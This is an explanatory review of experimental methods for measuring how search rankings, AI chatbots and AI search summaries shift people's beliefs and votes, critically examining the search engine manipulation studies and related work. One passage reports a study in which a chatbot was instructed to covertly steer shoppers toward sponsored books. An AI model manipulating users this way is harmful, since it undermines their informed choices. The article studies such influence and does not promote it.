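# Controlled information environments for measuring how AI changes what people believe

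## Why researchers fix what people can read

A fixed information environment is an experimental setting in which the researcher decides in advance what a participant can read or be told. Researchers use these settings to find out whether an AI system changes what people believe. A participant might search a small collection of documents that nobody outside the study can alter, look at a search results page that the researcher put together beforehand, or question a chatbot that draws only on material the researcher supplied. Participants then report what they think, and the researcher compares the answers of groups that saw different things.

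How AI changes what people believe has become a more pressing question as more people use it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% said they used AI chatbots and 60% said they read the AI summaries that appear above many search results. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) lists persuasion and manipulation as one way AI could damage people's capacity to form accurate beliefs. Finding out how much a particular tool changes a particular reader's beliefs takes experiments, and the obvious way of measuring it does not work.

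### What goes wrong when one compares users

People who use a chatbot to learn about a topic differ from people who use a search engine before either tool has influenced them, so comparing what the two groups believe does not isolate the chatbot's effect. Pew Research Center found that 54% of adults under 30 use chatbots to search for information, compared with 20% of those aged 65 and over. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which tracks browsing on home computers, also reports that adoption of ChatGPT varies substantially with household demographics, and that earlier browsing habits predict a good part of the variation. A difference in belief between chatbot users and search users could therefore be due to age rather than to the tool they used.

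However, *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) recorded the browsing of 226 people who had agreed to install tracking software, and found that chatbot users closely resembled the rest. They were only somewhat younger and slightly more likely to be students or unemployed. Most of the sample was recruited through Facebook advertisements, so the finding may not apply to the general population. Even if the two groups had similar demographics, they would still differ in what they ask. About a third of the chatbot conversations in the same data were requests to create something. Among the requests for information, some 60% sought an explanation and only about 4% a plain fact. In a diary study, *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), 96% of the entries from Google users described starting with a broad, exploratory query, compared with 67% of those from ChatGPT users.

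What the tools show also depends on the question. Gholami and colleagues found that people visited an average of 17.2 websites in search sessions where an AI summary appeared and 12.1 where none did. Google tends to show summaries for complex or exploratory queries, which lead to more browsing anyway, so the difference doesn't show that summaries make people read more widely.

The main difficulty in studying belief is that people's beliefs shape the questions they ask. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people for their views on six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine and the future of gas prices, and then asked what they would type into Google to learn more. Raters who did not know the hypothesis scored the direction of each search term. These scores correlated weakly with people's prior beliefs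 on every topic (r between 0.13 and 0.24). When another 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. So a person can type a query that reflects their belief, read results that favor it, and finish with roughly the same belief. Researchers who only compared users would attribute that final belief to the tool.

Random assignment removes the first of these problems. If chance decides who gets the chatbot, the groups (called arms) will on average match in age, education and prior belief, but they may still differ in what people then ask and read. *Search or Chat?* (2026) randomly assigned participants either to a search page showing live web results or to a chatbot running the model gpt-5-mini. Any difference that emerges is a real effect of the assignment, but it might come from the sources, the amount of text, the wording, the number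 of questions people asked or the experience of conversing with a machine. The design cannot separate these causes because it uses a bundled treatment, meaning that several things differ between the arms at once. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this fault among the threats to a trial and calls it a non-equivalent control condition.

Bundled comparisons can help a school choose between two tools, because the school wants to know what each whole package does. But their internal validity, the degree to which a measured difference can be attributed to what the researcher varied, applies only to the package as a whole. The result doesn't show which part to change, and it may no longer hold after either company updates its product.

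### Beliefs, attitudes and how researchers measure them

In this literature, a belief is how likely someone thinks a claim is to be true, and an attitude is how far someone favours something. One can change without the other. For example, a resident may come to think a new tram line is more likely to run over budget but still want it just as much. Researchers often measure belief with a slider from 0 to 100%, or with a short scale between two opposed claims, and attitude with a scale of support or agreement. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), which gave search and chat users the same closed set of documents, used a six-point attitude scale with no neutral point, so that everyone had to take a side. The distinction between belief and attitude is not always clear. Leung and Urminsky refer to beliefs throughout, but their question about the impact of nuclear energy, paired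 with the search terms "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", is closer to a measure of attitude than their question about whether gas prices will rise.

Researchers usually ask participants what they believe before exposure and again after it. Since people differ far more from each other than they shift in half an hour, subtracting the first answer from the second removes a lot of noise. However, the first question also tells participants what the study is about, and some may then give the answer they think the researcher wants, which is called a demand effect.

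Researchers can also skip the first question and rely on random assignment to make the arms alike. In six studies with 1,658 participants, Leung and Urminsky assigned each person one of two opposed search terms, had them run it on Google, and compared opinions afterwards. Opinions followed the assigned term on all six topics. But being told to search for "caffeine health risks" also hints at the answer the researchers expect. To test whether this mattered, they gave another 251 people different search terms and then showed them all the same page of results. Beliefs did not differ between the groups (p = 0.52), which is decent evidence that the search results caused the differences in the main studies. However, this test covered only caffeine, and people might be more likely to guess at the expected answer on a politically charged topic.

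Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert a gap into a standardized effect, d, which is the difference between two arms' averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. A d of 0.5 means the average person in one arm scores half a standard deviation above the average person in the other. Across the six studies, d ranged from 0.29 for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. When the outcome is a percentage, percentage points are clearer. In another of their experiments, 52% of students who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks. The gap is 16 percentage points, or 44% in relative terms.

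A researcher who measures several outcomes and can analyse each in several ways can nearly always find something that looks like an effect. The main safeguard is preregistration, in which the researcher deposits a dated plan of the hypotheses, outcomes and analysis before collecting data, so that readers can compare the paper with the plan. Leung and Urminsky preregistered 14 of their 21 studies.

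### Three layers a researcher can freeze

The researcher can freeze the documents, the retrieval and ranking that determine which of them reach the participant, and the wording an assistant uses to report them. Freezing each of these raises internal validity but usually lowers ecological validity, which is how far a result holds in ordinary life. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats ecological validity as a judgement rather than a computable statistic. That seems right, and it is one reason people disagree about these experiments. The loss of ecological validity can be considerable, since effects in field experiments, one of which ran for eight weeks, can be far smaller than effects in the laboratory.

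A closed corpus is a fixed set of documents, chosen by the researcher, that a search tool or assistant uses as its only source. If a list of links and a chatbot both draw on the same corpus, a difference in belief between the groups using them reflects how each tool selects and presents the material. It cannot come from one tool having access to better or more slanted sources. Melumad and Yun (2025) rely on this logic in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. They argue, from seven experiments with 10,462 people, that AI summaries leave readers with shallower knowledge even when the core facts are the same.

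A closed corpus removes the web's size, its constant change, most of its rubbish and the chance to check a claim elsewhere. The researcher also chooses the balance of opinion, which may be nothing like what a person would meet at home. Participants still don't all read the same material. For example, one might open two documents out of forty, while another gets a digest of five.

**Retrieval and ranking.** Here the researcher decides which items come up, and in what order. Leung and Urminsky built a search page that participants took for a trial version of a new search engine. People named a food or drink and typed whatever query they liked. The page ignored the query and displayed the top ten Google results for that item's "health benefits" or its "health risks", as chance decided. Those who saw the benefits results afterwards rated the item at 4.30 on average, and those who saw the risks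 results at 3.62. Prior belief cannot explain the gap, because the usual path from belief to query to results was cut. (The researchers fixed the query behind the results, but the pages themselves still came from Google.)

People who get poor results ordinarily rephrase the question, and this kind of control prevents them from doing so. Even so, participants in the two arms rated the results as about equally useful and relevant, so the substitution does not seem to have spoiled the task. The query's influence also appears limited. In a separate caffeine study, prior beliefs predicted later beliefs with a slope of 0.64 when people used their own search terms and 0.55 when everyone used the same broad one. The difference was statistically detectable, but most of the association between prior and later beliefs remained.

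What people read is harder to fix with a chatbot than with a list of links, because a chatbot composes new text each time. Researchers commonly tie its answers to a chosen corpus with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model is given documents found for the query and writes its answer from them. The system that Sharma and colleagues built searches a database for passages close in meaning to the participant's question. It then pastes those passages into the model's prompt, along with the conversation so far and an instruction to base the reply on them. The researcher controls the documents and the rule that retrieves them, but has less control over the wording, since the model may stress one passage over another or add something it learned in training.

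Participants in the same arm of an experiment are all sure to read the same words only if the AI's answer is written beforehand. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people saved ChatGPT replies to opposing queries. People's beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which reply they read, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view. Because the text is fixed, researchers can examine every sentence that might have caused the effect. However, participants cannot ask follow-up questions, so the experiment leaves out much of what distinguishes a chatbot from an article.

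An instructed assistant is a looser alternative. The researcher sets a live model's goal, stance or permitted facts, but its wording varies. In another of their studies, 793 people asked a chatbot their own question about age and mental ability. One version was instructed to give the most relevant answer and the other to cover several perspectives, both in about 250 words at most. Average beliefs afterwards were 3.40 and 3.98 respectively. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) applies the same idea to shopping. Two of its arms used the same eBook catalogue and chat interface, but in one the model was also instructed to steer people towards sponsored books. In that arm 61.2% picked a sponsored book, substantially more than in the arms that relied on placement alone. The study measured choices rather than beliefs, but its design shows how to change one thing at a time.

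### A worked example with two document sets and two interfaces

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher wants to know whether chat makes people more likely to believe that a certain supplement shortens colds. The researcher prepares two document sets, a balanced one with ten articles for the claim and ten against, and a slanted one with sixteen for and four against. Each set can be read through a list of links or a chat. The researcher randomly assigns 800 participants to the four combinations of document set and interface, 200 to each. Afterwards, participants rate how likely the claim is to be true, from 0 to 100%. The standard deviation within each group is 20 points.

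| Mean belief (%) | List of links | Chat | Chat minus links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced documents | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Slanted documents | 58 | 68 | 10 |
| Slanted minus balanced | 8 | 16 | |

The effect of content is the average of the two differences in the bottom row, (8 + 16) / 2 = 12 percentage points, or d = 12 / 20 = 0.6. The effect of the interface is the average of the right-hand column, (2 + 10) / 2 = 6 points, or d = 0.3. The interaction, which is how much the effect of one factor depends on the other, is 16 − 8 = 8 points, or equivalently 10 − 2. Chat doubles the effect of a slant, from 8 points to 16. The average interface effect of 6 points describes neither situation well, because chat makes a difference of only 2 points when the documents are balanced and 10 when they are slanted.

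Now suppose the researcher had compared only a live search engine with a live chatbot, and the search engine happened to return balanced sources while the chatbot drew on slanted ones. Mean belief would be 50 with the search engine and 68 with the chatbot, and the researcher would naturally conclude that chatbots raise belief by 18 points. But slanted sources add 8 of those points even in a list of links, chat adds 2 even with balanced sources, and the other 8 appear only when chat and slanted sources are combined. The researcher could not separate these three effects with only two means. If the search engine had instead returned the slanted sources and the chatbot the balanced ones, the means would have been 58 for search and 52 for chat. Chat would have seemed to lower belief by 6 points, although it raises belief with either set of sources.

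With these numbers, the full design has a standard error of about 1.4 points for each of the two main effects and 2.8 points for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effects would take four times as many people, so a study large enough to detect the main effects can easily miss the interaction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a trial designed to detect a main effect of d = 0.4 that has only a 10% chance of detecting a plausible difference between novices and experts.

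How well a chat interface performs also depends on whether it replaces an older tool or is added to it. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) had people look for live events with filters, chat, or both, and measured in dollars how much they valued the event they chose. The averages were $27.93 with filters, $24.97 with chat, and $30.44 with both, and chat alone did significantly worse than the combination.

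The document sets have the same weakness. The sixteen favourable articles may also be newer, better written or fuller of personal stories than the unfavourable ones, in which case "slant" is a bundle too. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) shows that randomly assigning people to texts does not fix this. In its example, social media posts with profanity may also discuss different topics from posts without it. The same text cannot both have and lack an attribute, so the paper compares texts that are alike in other measured features, φ. The effect is the average of μ(1, φ) − μ(0, φ) over a chosen mix of features, where μ(1, φ) is the average outcome for texts with the attribute and features φ, and μ(0, φ) is the average for texts with the same features but without the attribute. The estimate still includes the effects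 of any other differences between the texts that φ does not capture.

The older remedy is to match texts carefully by hand. Ben-Michael and Branson describe an experiment on bystanders that used four professionally produced videos of a crime, which shared details such as location but varied the race of the victim and the perpetrator. The videos were closely matched, but the conclusions rest on only four of them. A random sample of real crime footage would represent the world better, but race would still be correlated with other features of the footage. They propose drawing many texts or images from a generative model or a large database, then adjusting the draw so that those with and without the attribute being studied resemble each other. For the supplement study, researchers would create dozens of slanted and balanced sets, matched on features such as length and date, and give each participant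 one at random.

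## Simulated search engines with manipulated rankings

The oldest experiments of this kind use a fixed set of web pages and vary only the order in which a search engine lists them. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five such experiments, with 4,556 participants in total, which tested whether the ranking can change how undecided people vote. People tended to move towards whichever candidate the ranking favoured, which Epstein and Robertson called the search engine manipulation effect (SEME). *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), written testimony to the US Senate, reprints their paper in full. The effect is real in the laboratory, but the figures usually quoted for it are easy to misread.

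### The procedure

Each of the first three experiments had 102 participants from the San Diego area. Participants read short biographies of two candidates and rated both for overall impression, trust and liking. They marked on a scale from −5 to +5 how likely they were to vote for one or the other, and said whom they would choose if they had to vote that day. They then spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine the researchers had built. Kadoodle listed 30 real web pages, six to a screen, and participants could open any of them and stop whenever they felt they had read enough. Then they answered the same questions again.

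Kadoodle searched a closed corpus of 30 pages, the same for every participant. Three raters had scored how strongly each page favoured Julia Gillard or Tony Abbott, and the researchers used the scores to create three rankings. One ran from the most pro-Gillard pages to the most pro-Abbott, another reversed this order, and the third favoured neither candidate. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one ranking. Neither the participants nor the assistants who supervised them knew the hypothesis or who was in which group.

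People mostly open the results at the top, so changing the order of the same pages changes what they read. Epstein and Robertson compared the clicks on Kadoodle, their mock search engine, with a log of about 300 million clicks on a real one, and the two patterns correlated at 0.90. This is good evidence that people used Kadoodle much as they would an ordinary search engine. It also means that people given the pro-Gillard ranking read mainly pro-Gillard pages.

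Epstein and Robertson chose Australia's 2010 election, between Gillard and Abbott, because Americans would have few existing opinions about the candidates. Participants rated their familiarity with them at only 1.4 out of 10. The election was also over, so the experiment could not affect it. Using this election with American participants makes a shift in opinion easy to detect but also easy to produce, since they knew almost nothing about the candidates and had no stake in who won. A fourth experiment repeated the procedure online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states.

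The fifth experiment addressed this weakness. During India's 2014 national election, the researchers recruited 2,150 English-speaking voters who described themselves as undecided and had not yet voted. Each saw a ranking that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. They rated their familiarity with the three men at between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10, and they were surrounded by the competing messages of a real campaign. There was no neutral ranking this time, but the researchers could still compare the three groups.

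### Vote Manipulation Power

Epstein and Robertson's main measure is Vote Manipulation Power (VMP). They take everyone who saw a biased ranking and count how many chose the favoured candidate before the search (x) and after it (x′). Then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x.

Suppose 40 of 100 people favour a candidate before the search and 56 do afterwards. VMP is (56 − 40) / 40 = 40%, but the candidate's net gain is 16 percentage points. The same gain would give a VMP of 80% if the candidate had started with 20 supporters, and 20% with 80. VMP is roughly double the shift in points when two candidates start about level, and triple the shift when three candidates start equally popular.

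The vote counts in the 2015 paper allow both calculations:

| Experiment | People who saw a biased ranking | Chose the favoured candidate, before → after | VMP | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, second | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, third | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
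| India | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

The American effects are large even in percentage points. In the online experiment, 69.9% of participants who saw the pro-Gillard ranking chose Gillard after the search, compared with 53.9% of those who saw the neutral ranking and 32.6% of those who saw the pro-Abbott one. This comparison relies only on random assignment, not on the first vote.

Some people misread VMP as a share of voters. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in Epstein's series, misreports the 2015 study as showing that biased results can shift the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". The 80% is the VMP for moderate Republicans in the American online sample, the highest among the many subgroups the researchers examined. The width of its confidence interval implies that only about 20 of these people favoured the relevant candidate beforehand,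 so the figure reflects a net gain of about 16 votes.

The computer scientist Katharina Zweig traces the 20% to the Indian experiment. In *Watching the watchers* (2017), she points out that the measured VMP there was 10.6%, and that it rises to 19.8% only if one removes the people who moved away from the favoured candidate. The counts support this, since 133 people moved towards the candidate and 56 moved away, and the higher figure leaves out only the second group. Epstein and Robertson argue that a search company could identify such contrary voters and not show them the biased ranking. A company may be able to do that, but the researchers identified these voters only from how they had already responded, and some of them may simply have been wavering.

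Zweig also objects that VMP adds together the effects of opposite manipulations, although a real manipulator would favour one candidate. This seems only partly right. VMP adds the starting supporters together too, so it is a legitimate average of relative increases, and it exaggerates the effect only when someone reads it as a proportion of people. But the average can hide large differences between candidates. In the first San Diego experiment, Gillard went from 8 votes to 22 among those who saw the ranking that favoured her, while Abbott went from 23 to 24 among those who saw the ranking that favoured him. For India, Zweig prefers to say that the rankings shifted between 2% and 4% of voters, depending on the candidate, which is much clearer.

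### Replication, bias alerts and other topics

The effect was almost the same size with a different pair of unfamiliar politicians. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) used the contest between David Cameron and Ed Miliband in the days before the 2015 British election. They recruited 3,600 people online, 86% of them American. A third of the participants saw the rankings with no warning. In this group, VMP was 39.0%, compared with 37.1% in the earlier online experiment, and the shift was 19 points, compared with 18.6. The researchers made their code and data public.

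The remaining participants saw one of two alerts. The simpler one, a banner above the results stating that the ranking was biased towards a named candidate, reduced VMP to 22.1%. The more detailed one added a label beside each result showing which candidate the page favoured, and reduced VMP to 13.8%. The shift fell from 19 points to 11 with the banner alone and to 6.5 with the labels added. People who saw the labels spent more time on lower-ranked pages, particularly around the sixteenth result, where the list switched from one candidate to the other. So the labels probably worked in part by getting people to read pages that favoured the other candidate. But some of the reduction may be a demand effect, since the alerts made the purpose of the study fairly obvious.

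Epstein and colleagues conclude that only alternating the results, one for each candidate in turn, eliminated the effect completely. That is true almost by definition, since an alternating list favours no candidate. The alternating list was the experiment's neutral ranking, so it is better thought of as a baseline than as a remedy the experiment tested.

Without alerts, few people seem to notice the bias. In San Diego, 75% of those with a fully slanted ranking showed no awareness of it. When the researchers disguised the slant by moving one page favouring the other candidate up to third place, nobody showed awareness. To avoid suggesting bias to participants, the researchers asked whether anything about the results had "bothered" them, then searched the replies for words such as "slanted". This method probably misses some people who noticed. Those who did show awareness moved further towards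 the favoured candidate than the rest, with a VMP of 67.9% against 36.8% in the British experiment. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people take a high ranking as an endorsement. However, participants weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, so the comparison can't show that noticing it made them easier to persuade.

The same method also changes opinions on subjects other than candidates. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) recruited 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic they were asked about. The topics were whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. The number of people who held the favoured view rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for sexual orientation.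 For fracking, this was a rise from 136 to 178 out of 286 people, or 15 percentage points. The other two shifts were 13 and 10 points. Fracking had the largest shift even though half of its participants noticed the bias.

Participants knew most about sexual orientation, and their opinions on it shifted least. Three topics are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is consistent with the American election experiment, in which VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew more. Epstein and Li collected their data in March 2016, eight years before publication, so the study is weak evidence of how people treat search results now that AI summaries often appear above them.

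### Repeated exposure

In each of these experiments, participants searched only once. In ordinary life a biased search engine could show someone slanted results many times, so Epstein has long argued that the laboratory figures may be too low. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested this in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, using data from May 2016, when Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton were running for president. Undecided voters searched three times, with the same bias but a partly new set of pages each time, and voted again after each search.

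VMP rose from 14.3% after the first search to 20.2% after the second and 22.6% after the third. These percentages correspond to net gains of 12, 17 and 19 votes among 176 people, or 7, 10 and 11 percentage points. On the finer 11-point scale, the average movement was 0.40, then 0.58, then 0.60. Repetition seems to help, but the gains had nearly stopped by the third search, which is poor support for the idea that the effects of hundreds of exposures would keep adding up. Participants had also answered the same questions four times by the end, which makes a demand effect more likely. The study was not preregistered.

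Epstein, Newland and Tang found larger effects on two other simulated platforms. VMP rose from 49.7% to 69.1% over three rounds of biased tweets, and from 72.1% to 98.6% over three rounds of biased answers from a mock Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Both experiments again used Australian politicians whom the American participants barely knew. The platforms also differed from the search engine in both content and presentation, so it is hard to say how much of the larger effects came from the platform and how much from the unfamiliar candidates.

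### From the laboratory to an election

Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn in a two-way race as

W = i × u × VMP,

where i is the proportion of voters with internet access and u the proportion of those who are undecided. With 60% online, 10% undecided and a VMP of 20%, W is 1.2% of the vote. Zweig criticises the paper for describing VMP here as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, and the description is indeed wrong. The formula still works if the undecided voters start evenly split. A VMP of 20% then means that 10 in every 100 of them switch, and each switch changes the margin by two votes.

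The inputs are a bigger problem. The 20% is the paper's estimate of what a company could achieve with well-chosen rankings and careful targeting. With the 10.6% measured in India, the same calculation gives 0.6%. The formula also assumes that every undecided voter with internet access looks up the candidates, sees a heavily slanted ranking and is still influenced by it on polling day.

Epstein nevertheless drew a much stronger conclusion in an article for ProMarket, writing that Google "has likely been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper reports that nearly a quarter of national elections are won by margins under 3%, so a large enough effect could in principle decide many of them. But showing that Google has decided them would also require knowing how far its actual rankings favoured particular candidates, which an experiment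 can't reveal when the researcher sets the ranking.

VMP was much lower when participants knew the politicians well. It was 10.6% in India and between 11.5% and 14.3% after one search about Trump and Clinton, compared with between 36.7% and 63.3% for obscure foreign politicians in the 2015 experiments. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a national election, but the higher ones may be a fair guide to a local contest that few people follow.

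Kadoodle was also the participants' only source of information during the task, and they voted again right after reading. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might be temporary, and that attitude changes produced in a laboratory sometimes last only hours. They answer that real voters would see biased rankings repeatedly over weeks, and that rival candidates can respond to a television advertisement but not to a ranking on a search engine with no serious competitor. The second point explains why such an influence would be worrying if it existed, but doesn't show that it would survive everything else a voter hears in a campaign.

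The rankings were extreme. For the British experiment, Epstein and colleagues chose the 15 pages most favourable to each candidate, so the first screen showed only pages that strongly favoured one side. Participants also could not change the search query. Epstein and colleagues say their results should be treated as an upper bound on how much ranking bias can affect undecided voters. That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper's claim that the same experiments might have underestimated the effect.

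In *Why Is the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) So Large?*, Epstein and Robertson (2016) propose that search rankings have so much influence because people learn to trust the top results. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is nearly always at the top. They tested this idea on 168 American voters, who first did some practice searches. For half of them the correct answer was always the top result, and for the others it was never in the first two places. In the political search that followed, preferences shifted by 44.2% in the first group and by a statistically insignificant 17.1% in the second. If this explanation is right, the effect depends on people's experience with a particular tool and could weaken if its top results became less reliable.

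### Tests by other researchers

Most of the direct replications come from Epstein's own institute. One is the search-only condition of *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a study of AI-style answer boxes; the VMP in that condition was 44.1%. These studies agree, which shows that the procedure gives consistent results, but they use the same software, the same style of questions and usually the same online pool of participants.

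Epstein, Newland and Tang write that SEME has been replicated "fully or partially multiple times" and cite 13 works, six of which list Epstein as an author. Some of the other seven are not replications in any ordinary sense. For example, Ludolph and colleagues tested warnings about misleading information by showing people an even mixture of pages for and against vaccination in random order.

Another of the seven, *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021), found no effect of ranking. Draws and colleagues noticed that in earlier experiments, pages supporting the favoured view came first but were also in the majority on the first screen. People might have been giving extra weight to what they read first, or just adopting the view they encountered most often. To separate the two explanations, they showed participants ten results, with equal numbers for and against a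 proposition, such as that zoos should exist, and varied only the order. The study was preregistered and used five topics and three degrees of ranking bias.

Most participants changed their attitudes after reading, but the amount of change did not differ between the rankings. An exploratory analysis suggested that people had moved towards the majority view among the pages they opened. A null result can't exclude a small effect of order, but this one fits well with the Kadoodle experiments, where at least five of the six results on the first screen favoured the same candidate. Which pages a ranking makes easy to reach seems to matter much more than which of those pages comes first. Draws and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by White and Horvitz in which lopsided result pages shifted opinion compared with balanced ones, which independently supports the basic effect.

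Two further studies suggest that what people open matters. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), participants saw up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order. The degree of bias helped predict how far their opinions moved, but only among those who clicked through to an article. People who click may differ from people who don't, and random assignment doesn't fully rule out such differences as an explanation. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), which ranked the same 40 results in different ways, 19% of participants abandoned the search, probably in reaction to views they disliked. Epstein, Newland and Tang excluded anyone who left Kadoodle without opening a page, which can make an effect look stronger than it would be among everyone who sees the results.

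A more lifelike design would let the search continue past one query. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) simulated sessions of three queries, in which some results pages were biased and others were balanced or showed opposing views, and recorded attitudes at the start and after each query. Researchers can then distinguish total movement from lasting movement. Someone who shifts two points towards a view after the first query and two points back after the second has moved four points in total but ended where they began. A study that stopped after one query would have recorded a two-point effect.

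## Mock results pages and prewritten AI answers

People who got the same ranking on Kadoodle could still open different pages. Prewritten AI answers remove this variation.

Epstein's group took a step in this direction by testing answer boxes, the short replies that Google began placing above its results in 2014. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, published in 2022, describes three experiments in which 1,736 Americans chose between two candidates for prime minister of Australia. Biased answer boxes shifted voting preferences by up to 38.6%. A single spoken answer from a simulated Alexa shifted them by more than 40%, and several answers with the same bias by more than 65%. These figures are presumably VMPs, like the group's others, so the shifts in percentage points would be smaller. Participants again knew very little about the candidates. An answer box could also reduce the time people spent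 searching and the number of results they clicked, so a short answer may influence people partly by replacing pages they would otherwise have read.

### AI summaries of a balanced results page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, applied the same idea to AI search summaries. In April 2025 they recruited 2,004 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person saw one page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. It looked like a Google results page, with a query such as "what should i know about raw milk?" at the top, but participants couldn't click anything on it.

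Every page on a topic listed the same twelve mock results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. The researchers based them on material from credible sources such as US health agencies, but gave them made-up web addresses so that familiar names would not make one side more persuasive. A control group of about 400 people saw only these results. Four other groups of about 400 each also saw an AI summary, which stressed either benefits or harms and appeared either at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written the summaries in advance, in about 100 words each, from the same headlines and previews, so the control group had access to all the information in them.

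Afterwards, participants used six-point scales to rate the product or practice (on scales such as harmful to beneficial), their likelihood of consuming it, and their support for a restriction on it, such as limits on the sale of raw milk. The table shows how far each summary moved people towards its stance, compared with the page without a summary.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
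| Attitude | 0.38 points (d = 0.25) | 0.40 points (d = 0.27) |
| Intention | 0.15 points (d = 0.09), not significant | 0.35 points (d = 0.21) |
| Policy support | 0.06 points (d = 0.04), not significant | 0.34 points (d = 0.23) |

The attitude result is solid. People who read the two opposing summaries ended up 0.77 points apart, about half a standard deviation. Leung and Urminsky found a similar gap between readers of opposing ChatGPT replies.

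Xu and colleagues also conclude that summaries shift intentions and policy support, but their results only partly support this. Their main test asked whether the benefit and harm summaries, taken together, made any difference, and such a test can be significant even if only one kind has an effect. Only the harm summaries significantly affected these two outcomes. The results also don't show that harm summaries persuade better than benefit summaries, because the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.27 for intentions and 0.10 for policy support).

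Where a summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. A harm summary moved attitudes 0.26 points further at the top of the page than in the middle (d = 0.17). The difference for benefit summaries was 0.15 points and not significant, and placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. Together with the table, these figures imply that a summary in the middle of the page still moved attitudes by roughly 0.3 points. Moving summaries from the top to the middle would therefore probably remove less than half of their effect on attitudes.

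Xu and colleagues suggest that a summary can change people's minds without adding information because people use it as a shortcut. They also report that people spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one, and take this to show that both groups paid similar attention. But pages with a summary had about 100 more words, so people may well have read the summary instead of some of the results, and so seen a one-sided selection instead of a balanced one. This would fit the shorter searches in the answer box experiments and the results of the ranking experiments, where what people could easily reach seemed to matter more than its exact order.

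The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the AI. The control page had no summary, while the other pages had one that took a side and was credited to an AI. Adding a balanced summary would have isolated the effect of taking a side, and adding a one-sided summary credited to a human editor would have isolated the effect of crediting an AI. The results also rest on eight texts, one for each combination of topic and stance. Ben-Michael and Branson point out the same weakness in the bystander experiment, which used four videos.

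People who trusted AI more in general shifted their attitudes and intentions further towards the benefit summaries. With harm summaries, trust made a difference to intentions and policy support but not to attitudes. However, participants rated their trust after seeing the page, and finding the summary convincing may have led some to report more trust in AI. These findings are therefore weak evidence that trust makes people easier to persuade.

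The setting was artificial in other ways. Most participants finished the study, including the questionnaire, in about five minutes, and none had chosen to look up the topic. Researchers can avoid some of this by studying real searches. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), for example, reports a field experiment on how Google's summaries affect browsing. But researchers who study real searches lose control over what the summaries contain.

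### Framing and flattery

The summaries about raw milk and fluoride took an obvious side. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, instead tested whether a factually accurate account can shift opinions even when written without any instruction to persuade. The 1,912 participants read about two events in US history, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. The researchers randomly assigned them to read Wikipedia summaries, default GPT-4o summaries, or GPT-4o summaries with a liberal or conservative framing. For the default version, they asked the model to write as a historian and teacher.

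Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after the Wikipedia summaries, 3.57 after the default AI summaries (d = 0.14), 3.67 after the liberal ones (d = 0.28) and 3.36 after the conservative ones (d = −0.13).

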